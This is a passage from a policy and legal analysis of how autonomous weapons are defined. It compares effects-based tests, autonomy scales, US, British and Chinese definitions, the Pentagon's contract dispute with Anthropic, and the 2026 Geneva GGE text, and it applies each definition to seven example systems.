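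This test concerns a weapon's effects, so a learning system does not fail it merely because its individual choices cannot be predicted or explained. Russell compares autonomous weapons to chess programs, whose programmers do not know what move comes next. But a chess program can only move pieces on the board. Similarly, an operator may be unable to explain why a drone chose one tank before another, and still know that it can fly for only twenty minutes and attacks only tanks. A lack of explanation does make errors harder to foresee, but systems that engineers understand well can also go wrong. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft during an exercise, instead of the target the aircraft was towing.

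Testing can be used to estimate an upper limit on the error rate of a system that stops learning before it enters service. If a drone chooses correctly in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 500 drones from a swarm each attack once, that limit allows an average of up to 1.5 wrong attacks. These estimates hold only if the trials resemble the battlefield, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials did not cover.

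The calculation also hides the danger that Viveros Álvarez describes, because one drone's mistake can spread to the others through the information they share. In an extreme case, 997 launches in 1,000 would go perfectly, and in the other three all 500 drones would attack the wrong people. The average would still be 1.5 per launch, but it would be hard to say that the commander had limited the effects. Testing drones one at a time would not reveal this problem, so the whole swarm needs to be tested together. Even then, two reviewers could disagree about the same result, because IHL sets no acceptable error rate.

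A weapon that keeps learning in the field fits the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons best, because it is no longer the system that was tested. To address this, the 2025 draft would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A state could comply by freezing the software before launch, so machine learning does not in itself make a weapon indiscriminate.

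Reviewers can apply the "inherently indiscriminate" version before anyone uses the weapon, but it covers very few weapons. A weapon that is lawful in some realistic setting is not indiscriminate by nature. Viveros Álvarez argues that large swarms would never pass a weapon review, but Kallenborn accepts that they would endanger fewer civilians at sea, where warships are easier to recognise. A reviewer could therefore approve a swarm for naval combat and forbid its use in cities.

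The version of the definition that depends on circumstances covers more, but export officials cannot apply it because they do not know where or when anyone will use the weapon. They could ask for test results, a maximum flight time or a way to stop the attack, but those are features of the system, and the export rule would have to include them.

### The seven systems under the effects tests

The table uses the illustrative rates of one half for the swarm. For the other systems it considers the effects of a single use.

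| System | Comparable to a sarin attack? | Comparable to Hiroshima? | Can users anticipate and limit its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | No | No | Usually, in open water |
| Harpy | No | No | Depends on which radars are in the area and what surrounds them |
| Cheap quadcopter | No | No | Usually, since a pilot picks the target |
| Swarm of 1,000 | Yes, about 250 deaths | No | Depends on the place and on tests of the whole swarm |
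| Decision-support system | No effect of its own | No effect of its own | Depends on the weapons and on how carefully people check its advice |
| Cyberattack agent | Possibly | Only through an exceptional target | Doubtful if it spreads by itself |
| General-purpose model | No effect of its own | No effect of its own | Depends on what someone builds with it |

The cyberattack agent may be more likely than the swarm to fail the IHL test, because malicious software can keep spreading after drones would have run out of power. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, entered networks through Ukrainian accounting software and then disabled computers at companies around the world, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Iran, but its destructive instructions ran only on machines with a particular industrial configuration. An agent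 that chooses its own route could cause widespread damage like NotPetya or confine it to particular targets like Stuxnet, depending on the limits its developers build in.

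## Defining AI weapons by level of autonomy

A Harpy, which attacks radars without a person picking the target, can do the same damage as a missile that a pilot aims at the same radar, so a test based on effects can't distinguish them. Definitions based on autonomy are meant to, but states have written them so differently that they disagree about whether any autonomous weapon exists.

### Scales and loops

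Engineers graded automation by level long before anyone proposed to regulate it in weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At level 1 a person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at level 10 it acts on its own and decides whether to tell anyone what it has done.

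Soldiers and campaigners mostly use a shorthand. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it attacks without approval or supervision. The boundary between "in" and "on" the loop, which falls roughly between levels 5 and 6, looks like a good place for a legal line, because a weapon either needs a person's approval to attack or does not.

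The same weapon can be on both sides of that line. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. If the difference is only a setting or a standing order, an export official who licenses such a drone has to trust the customer not to change it.

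Autonomy also varies by function. A drone may fly home by itself but need a pilot to fire its missile, while the cheap quadcopter needs a pilot to find the target and then steers itself into it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale to rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The revised scale describes a machine much better, but it gives four ratings where a treaty needs a yes or no. Averaging them would be meaningless. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that levels of autonomy were not much help to designers either.

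It is also unclear how much equipment to count as one system. In *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguishes autonomous munitions from the platforms that carry them and from "operational systems" that plan for a whole force. A missile that only executes commands has no autonomy of its own, but a computer might issue those commands.

Finally, the scales do not measure how much the person decides. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their system had classified as a missile, killing both men on board. A human was in the loop, but according to a British inquiry the crew had about a minute to decide. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender recommended. The Israeli military says its analysts examine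 targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, he was formally in the loop but contributed very little, and someone on the loop with ten minutes and a clear picture might have more control.

### The American directive of 2012 and 2023

The best-known national definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that a human supervises and can override (human on the loop) as well as those that operate without supervision (human out of the loop). A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a person has selected.

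One definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, and the other on how its owner "intended" it to be used. A drone that can attack alone therefore fits both definitions if the army that owns it intends to use it only with an operator's approval.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced "human operator" with "operator", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person. It made a more useful change by limiting "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excluding "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". The Harpy's status was debatable under the old wording, but it is fairly clearly autonomous under the new wording because it searches for a type of target.

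Even the clearer phrase can be hard to apply on a battlefield. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted for the individual tanks.

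The revision also dropped a safeguard. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost its radio link would not pick new targets by itself. The 2023 text instead requires senior review for weapons with an autonomous mode, but exempts weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. This change may matter more than the missing word "human", because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone.

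The directive does not ban any weapon, as Breaking Defense noted when the 2023 version came out. It requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt as long as they do not target people, so the US Navy can keep its Phalanx guns without this approval. Both versions exclude mines and cyber capabilities. The United States could adopt a broad definition because it had exempted the weapons it already relied on, and because weapons that met the definition only needed extra approval.

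### British and Chinese definitions

Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly. Its defence ministry's 2011 doctrine, largely repeated in 2017, described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action. A machine that followed preset rules was "automated", however little human involvement it needed, so the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns did not count as autonomous. No weapon of the time could understand a commander's intent, so ministers could say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, without withdrawing any weapon from service.

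In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments. British policy has since shifted towards describing what people must do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, gives the current British standard as "appropriate human oversight".

China's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons:

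- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations

China's definition apparently covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. An army is unlikely to order such a weapon, because a machine that attacks whatever it meets and cannot be stopped would endanger its own side. A weapon with an off switch falls outside the definition. In April 2018, China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Under its own definition, the ban would not have required China to give up any weapons.

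In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, with the same five features, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous if people keep control and can suspend them at any time. China was more candid this time, because it acknowledged that there were autonomous weapons to regulate. But the acceptable class included almost everything an army might want, and there was a gap between the two classes. For example, a weapon that attacks only radars but cannot be recalled after launch seems to belong to neither.

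In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued against treating all autonomous weapons as futuristic. She defined them as weapons that can independently select and engage targets based on information they gather, and concluded that armies already had them. Horowitz's *Why Words Matter* (2016) warns against the opposite mistake of defining them so broadly that they include guided weapons armies have used for decades. Both risks are real, but the British and Chinese governments had an obvious incentive to define the weapons too narrowly.

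### The seven systems under three national definitions

| System | US directive, 2023 | Older British test | China's five features, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when it defends its ship | No, it follows preset rules | No, the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Autonomous | No, it follows preset rules | No, it attacks only radars |
| Cheap quadcopter | Semi-autonomous, since a pilot picks the target | No | No |
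| Swarm of 1,000 | Autonomous, unless an operator assigns it a specific target group | Only if it can plan from a general instruction | Only if nobody can stop it, it attacks regardless of target and it keeps learning |
| Decision-support system | Not by itself, since people decide | Probably not | No |
| Cyberattack agent | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities | Arguably yes | No, it carries no lethal payload |
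| General-purpose model | No, it is not a weapon system | Arguably an autonomous system, but not a weapon | No |

The American and British columns are nearly opposite. The American directive depends on who picks the target, so it covers the Phalanx and the Harpy, which are both decades old. The British test depends on whether the machine understands its instructions, so it excludes both. Its best match is the cyberattack agent, which receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps. The British test may therefore already cover some software, although it seemed to put autonomous weapons in the future, and it still excludes a drone that hunts radars by itself. Officials would also have to decide whether a language model really "understands" an instruction, which philosophers have not settled and an inspector could not settle either.

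No entry in the Chinese column is a clear yes. The closest is a swarm deliberately built to be unstoppable and indiscriminate, and the general rules of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. No weapon category covered it, so Anthropic and the Pentagon had to settle by contract whether it could be used in autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts their dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them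 but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

Neither side's phrase defines an autonomous weapon. "Lethal autonomous warfare" is not a term in Directive 3000.09, and it could cover anything from a missile-defence gun to a swarm that hunts people. "All lawful uses" covers whatever the law permits, and the United States has no general law against autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's clause would therefore have allowed any autonomous weapon that complied with the laws of war and had official approval.

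Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell publicly said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Read literally, this phrase excludes the Harpy, because people launch it. The assurance therefore rules out few weapons, almost as few as China's five features describe.

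On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. On 27 August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation that Hegseth made under a different statute. The majority found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented.

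Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record in earlier cases suggests it will probably agree. But both lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final ruling is unlikely to establish which weapons the term "lethal autonomous warfare" covers.

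OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a clause under which OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause may rule out very little on paper, because it relies on other rules to define when human control is required. The Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

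OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to its policies as they stood at signing, even if they change later. The text only partly supports this, because the sentence on testing cites the directive of 25 January 2023 but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) raised this question on 2 March, three months before it became a practical issue.

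OpenAI also relies on providing its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its link, but less so for software in a data centre that assigns targets to hundreds of connected drones. Still, OpenAI has more ways to enforce its terms than Anthropic had, because it keeps control of its safety software. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

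### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of the text. The memorandum contains no new definition, but it requires the update to fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster and ensuring that no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on. The second aim seems to be a response to the Anthropic dispute.

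A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, particularly one that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Congress has also considered a bill that would put parts of the directive into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the same bill. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definition is still the one to use.

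Analysts have used the opening to propose changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, when the software that commands a whole force may be picking the targets. It would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that only gives orders to weapons. This definition would cover the larger systems that Horowitz described. It would also cover a decision-support system once an army let it order strikes without approval.

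But the CSIS paper also includes any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The terms are also hard to use consistently. The paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in the next sentence calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous". Just Security would keep the existing definitions and add worked examples, which is a smaller improvement but probably easier to apply.

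### From levels to critical functions

When the ICRC brought experts together in 2014, it focused on a weapon's "critical functions" rather than its overall autonomy. The definition it settled on covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. The American directive had already used "select and engage" in 2012, but the ICRC left out the directive's exclusions and its references to the owner's intent.

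This definition solved several of the problems with levels of autonomy. It doesn't count flight and navigation, so a drone isn't classed as an autonomous weapon just because it can land itself. The machine doesn't have to understand or learn anything, which avoids the difficulties of the British and Chinese wording. The definition also covers weapons already in service, so the ICRC could study how armed forces control them, for instance by limiting a gun like the Phalanx to certain targets and a small area.

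A definition based on the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets without a person covers a broad range of weapons, including missile defences, the Harpy and arguably even landmines. No major military power would agree to ban them all, so a treaty that starts from this definition needs another rule to separate the weapons it prohibits from those it only regulates. The definition is partly useful for export controls, because an official can ask what the software does with a target, but the answer may depend on a setting.

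The meaning of "select" is also unsettled. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A decision-support system that marks a building for attack does not select it under the 2012 definition, but arguably does under the 2023 one.

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared how states, NATO and the ICRC define these weapons. They found that the definitions stress different aspects of the weapons, which makes it harder to agree on rules. Their own definition covers artificial agents that can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention and that are deployed to exert physical force. The word "or" makes this definition much wider than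 the ICRC's, because a weapon that identifies targets by itself could qualify even if a person fires it. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that result. They treat autonomy as a property of the machine, and human control as something its users may add or leave out.

The Altius can attack on its own but reportedly waits for approval. A legal definition has to depend either on what such a weapon can do or on what its operators allow it to do. In September 2026, the government experts in Geneva chose to base the definition on what the weapon can do.

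## The 2026 Geneva text: defining by what a system is capable of doing

The most widely accepted description of autonomous weapons comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, at the end of a three-year mandate, the GGE adopted by consensus a report that describes LAWS in paragraph 25. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. They included the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine, which all have weapons that the text might cover.

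Diplomats called paragraph 25 a "working characterization" to avoid the word "definition", but it does the same job, because it marks out the weapons to which the rest of the report applies. This table compares its main sentence, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!, with the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025:

| Element | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The system | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
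| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absence of a person | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Three sub-paragraphs qualify the main sentence. Sub-paragraph (a) covers what people may decide before an attack, (b) keeps a system in the category even if its user kills nobody with it, and (c) allows for later changes. Delegations argued over most of this text until the final week. The UN's disarmament office lists a new proposal for paragraph 25 dated 31 August and a revised draft report dated 3 September (UNODA, 2026).

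### Components "operating together"

A LAWS can consist of several separate objects. A radar on a hill, software in a command post and a launcher ten kilometres away can together find and attack a target without human help. The drafters had to cover such systems without covering every device that sends data to a weapon.

Earlier drafts referred to an "integrated" combination, and the December draft added "functionally", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* notes. Delegations understood "functionally integrated" differently, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the debate on the morning of 31 August. Russia wanted to be sure that the text covered systems whose launchers and control equipment are in separate units. Israel feared that the phrase would cover sources of information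 that a weapon relies on but that are not part of it. The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than each component, performs the functions.

That afternoon the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replaced the phrase with "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" but that delegations were less likely to read it in different ways.

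Aurel Sari doubts in EJIL: Talk! that the meaning is the same. He argues that under the older wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon could not work without it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the system, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" contains no such test. In a military network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change with each attack. Nobody could list the parts of such a system in advance. Sari adds that the word "capable", read literally, might cover sensors and software merely because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review them as parts of a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

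Sari's point about the boundary is stronger than his point about capability. Under the adopted sentence, the combination must be "capable of" attacking, so a lone sensor does not qualify just because someone could connect it to a launcher. But once someone has connected it, the text sets no minimum contribution for the sensor to count as part of the weapon. The Chair's explanation shows what he intended but provides no test. Australia said the drafters did not aim to cover decision-support systems that pass information to a LAWS, yet the main sentence does not exclude them.

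This uncertainty is manageable in a weapon review, because the reviewer can examine the network that the armed forces plan to use. It would be much worse for an export official, who sees only a radar or a software package and would have to find out what the buyer will connect it to. India raised a related concern, that many of the components have more civilian than military uses, and asked for a separate paragraph to protect peaceful technology.

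### Capability instead of design purpose

"Is capable of" means much the same as "can". The argument was over whether to replace either of them with "designed to".

Israel preferred "designed to" because the CCW's existing protocols, such as those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, define weapons by their design. India leaned the same way but did not insist. China went further and proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that without such a limit, the text might include munitions built to light up a battlefield or mark a target, because they could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances.

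The Chair answered with the example of the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found very effective against tanks. Norway pointed out that design intent is hard to prove and designers build most weapons to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. A test based on lethal design would therefore limit the category to anti-personnel systems. India itself conceded that the words "primarily designed" in the incendiary weapons protocol had led to disputes.

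The Chair's proposal of 31 August nearly reintroduced design purpose into the definition by accident. It dropped "can" and described components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target". Ireland objected that readers might take "to" as a reference to what the designers intended. Britain, the United States and several others also asked to restore "can", while Israel and Greece preferred the text without it.

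On 4 September, before the GGE adopted the paragraph, the Chair read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its main function matters. The GGE had considered proposals to use each of these criteria and had not adopted them. No delegation challenged the Chair when he invited comments.

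The capability test avoids the gap that lets white phosphorus escape the rules on incendiary weapons, because a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the category by advertising a harmless purpose for it. The drawback, as China's example shows, is that a marking munition that finds its own targets could count as a LAWS if it is heavy enough to kill.

Capability is also hard to define when it depends on software. A drone may have a targeting mode that its maker has switched off, or a camera and processor good enough to gain that mode in an update. The Chair's understandings leave open whether "capable" refers to the drone as configured or to what its hardware could do with different software. The first reading would exclude weapons that a software change could quickly make autonomous, while the second could include almost any modern drone.

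The understandings are only an oral statement. If a later treaty repeats the wording of paragraph 25, lawyers could use the Chair's remarks as evidence of what the negotiators meant, but the remarks would carry less weight than the text.

### Loss of life

The GGE's mandate is about "lethal" systems, but IHL has no such category, and it protects civilians from injury as well as death. The December draft therefore left lethality out of the main sentence. Sub-paragraph (b) provided that a LAWS was still a LAWS even if someone used it only to injure people or damage objects.

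Russia thought this went beyond the mandate and asked for the words "causing death to a person". India, Israel, South Korea and the United States supported "with lethal force", which the Chair included in his proposal of 31 August. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Belgium warned that "lethal force" might exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to be less than lethal. Switzerland suggested just "force", and Brazil "physical force".

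The Chair defended "lethal force" by citing its meaning in criminal law, which is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury. He resisted any wording about results because nobody knows the result until after the weapon is used. Norway and Pakistan made the same point. Yet the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes a result and is closer to Russia's request than to the Chair's proposal.

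The Chair recorded his understanding that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. A system therefore needs only the ability to kill, and under sub-paragraph (b) it still counts as a LAWS when it destroys an empty truck. Without this understanding, the new phrase would mean that a missile becomes a LAWS only once it has killed someone, which is the absurd result Norway feared.

Read this way, the condition excludes few armed systems, since a warhead that can wreck a vehicle can also kill its driver. It probably excludes jammers and other equipment that only disables electronics. Both sides could accept it because Russia got its reference to death in the main sentence, and the definition still covered nearly all the weapons that mattered to the states that wanted a broad text.

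### "Identify" and the person operating the system

The American directive and the ICRC both base their definitions on selecting and attacking targets. The Geneva text adds identifying targets, and a system must be able to do all three to meet its definition. Reaching Critical Will reports that the December draft restored "identify" after an earlier version had left it out. Norway said that accepting this change was a big concession on its part.

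The extra word gives governments another way to argue that a weapon is outside the category. An army that has programmed a drone to recognize the shape of a tank could claim that its staff identified the target and that the drone only selected and attacked it. To block that argument, the December draft added a rule that a system still counts when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

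South Africa wanted the text to read "positively identify", to make certainty about the target part of the definition. Norway agreed that autonomous weapons should identify targets reliably, but objected to putting this in the definition. Under South Africa's wording, a weapon that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would fall outside the category, although it would be more worrying than one that could.

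The word "identify" may also exclude simple mines, because a pressure plate responds to weight and does not identify anything in the ordinary sense. A mine with a seismic sensor that recognises footsteps is a harder case. As Chile stressed, the text does not require artificial intelligence, so such a mine would not fall outside the definition merely because its sensor lacks machine learning.

The change from "human" to "human being" is stylistic, and was made because the United States found "human" awkward as a noun. The removal of "in the execution of these tasks" matters more. The December draft tied human intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging targets, so a person who only steered the drone to the area would not have intervened. The adopted wording does not specify what the person must do. A government could argue that steering is enough, but the argument is weak, because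 sub-paragraph (a) would have little purpose if any human involvement took a system outside the definition.

The text seems to cover weapons with a human "on the loop" as well as those with nobody watching. If an operator watches a gun and can stop it, the gun is still capable of attacking without her intervention.

### Target parameters and chosen targets

The adopted text keeps the rule on target parameters in a longer form. A system still falls within the category even if a human being has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Without this rule the category would be nearly empty, since every autonomous weapon attacks what someone has programmed it to look for.

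The June 2026 draft added an exception under which a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil explained that the drafters wanted to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that guide themselves to a target somebody has already chosen. Norway disliked the exception and called the June version a marked step back.

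Pakistan saw that the exception could cancel the rule. Soldiers usually describe a group of targets by its characteristics, so if "the enemy's tanks" counted as a group, a weapon that searched a whole region for tanks to attack would fall under the exception. The ICRC had the same worry about "tanks in general" and proposed the phrase "group of specific targets". The Chair kept "specific group of targets", arguing that the ICRC's version treated each member as an individual target and so made the word "group" superfluous.

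On 1 September Norway explained how it understood the phrase. The exception would apply to a vehicle with a particular licence plate, or to a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, even if nobody had singled out each tank. It would not apply to three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield, because being enemy combatants does not make them one group.

The Chair's recorded understanding is similar. It treats a specific group of targets as one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. If they give the system a category or class and it selects which objects to attack, the system remains a LAWS. The 2023 American directive draws a closely matching distinction between a discrete group and a type of target.

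The case of Norway's three combatants remains a problem. The Chair did not require the members of a group to be in one place, so an army could argue that it had determined a group by listing names. The same argument would apply to a thousand names loaded into drones with face recognition. Such a swarm would find, recognise and kill people without further human involvement, yet on this reading it would not be a LAWS. Norway's reading would count it as one and seems closer to the purpose of the text, but the Chair's statement does not make clear which reading is correct.

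Delegations also disagreed about timing. Brazil pointed out that a loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days, while the situation around the target changed completely. In response, the Chair added "and the moment of engagement" to the exception, so that personnel would have to determine both the target and the moment. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Singapore replied that nobody can fix the exact moment at which a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target.

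Türkiye objected that the exception should depend only on who designates the target. If timing also mattered, loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles would count as LAWS whenever they determined when to strike, even if a person had picked the target. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The Chair's final understandings specify who must determine the targets but not how long a weapon may then search for them, so a munition that searches for one particular command vehicle for two days is a borderline case.

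The exception also weakens the capability test, because it depends on what people do in a particular attack rather than on what the system can do. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, meets the definition in the main sentence because it can reportedly attack alone, but it could be a LAWS in one attack and an ordinary guided weapon in another, depending on whether an operator picks the target.

The rules on LAWS would apply whenever the machine chooses the target. A commander can work with that, but an export official could not, because the drone has no fixed status when it leaves the factory. An export rule based on paragraph 25 would probably have to limit the exception to weapons that cannot attack unless a person has chosen the target.

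### The seven systems under paragraph 25

| System | Is it a LAWS? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Yes | It picks its own targets and can shoot down a crewed aircraft |
| Harpy | Yes | Its crew sets a class of target, enemy radars, and the weapon finds one |
| Cheap quadcopter | No | A pilot picks the target |
| Swarm of 1,000 | Yes, unless personnel assign it a specific group of targets | The drones divide the targets among themselves |
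| Decision-support system | Not by itself; unclear as part of a network | It has no weapon, and people choose the targets |
| Cyberattack agent | Unclear | It may not be a weapon, and its ability to kill depends on what it attacks |
| General-purpose model | Not by itself | It could become a component of a LAWS |

The definition covers the Phalanx, even though some delegations had hoped to leave such weapons out. Czechia asked the GGE to exclude air and missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Norway thought including them would do no harm, since they raise few concerns about human control. The main sentence has no exception for defensive weapons, and a crew that switches the gun to automatic has approved a type of target rather than a particular missile. The Harpy is more clearly covered, although its makers and users might prefer that it were not.

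The quadcopter's status depends on its software. If an update lets it attack whatever it finds in an area, as in the Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported, the quadcopter becomes a LAWS when its crew uses that mode.

Paragraph 25 fits the swarm better than the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction does. A LAWS can consist of "one or more weapons", so nobody has to decide whether a thousand cooperating drones are one weapon or a thousand. Each drone would also qualify alone if it could choose a target and kill a person, so switching off the radio link would not exclude it.

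The text does not cover a decision-support system as long as officers really choose the targets. If an army sends the system's recommendations straight to armed drones, the software and the drones together fit the main sentence. The text does not address the intermediate case, where an officer approves each recommendation after a few seconds. He has formally determined the target, so the exception would seem to apply however little thought he gave it.

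The largest disagreement is over systems like the cyberattack agent. Belgium wanted the text to be able to cover cyber weapons, while Brazil proposed "physical force" partly to leave out systems without physical effects. The adopted wording does not clearly favour either position. An agent that shuts down fuel depots will not usually kill anyone, but one that can also open a dam is capable of killing, and the definition is supposed to depend on what a system is capable of doing. A government that wanted to keep its cyber operations out of the discussion could still argue that software is not a weapon covered by a convention on conventional weapons.

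The text covers a general-purpose model only once a customer or someone else builds it into a system that finds and attacks targets, and the model's developer may never learn that this has happened.

### What the text is for

Paragraph 25 neither bans nor permits anything. Other paragraphs of the report contain prohibitions and requirements for LAWS, but these are not binding. France added that a weapon outside the description remains subject to IHL. The low stakes help explain why states that own these weapons accepted a text broad enough to cover the Phalanx. They might have refused if accepting it had meant giving the Phalanx up.

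Türkiye was especially careful to limit what it had agreed to. In a statement on 4 September, it said that the report was a technical reference that creates no new obligations, and that the characterisation was descriptive and open to later understandings. It also opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards a legally binding instrument. A state can hold these views and still join the consensus, so agreement on wording is weaker evidence of agreement on rules than the number of countries suggests.

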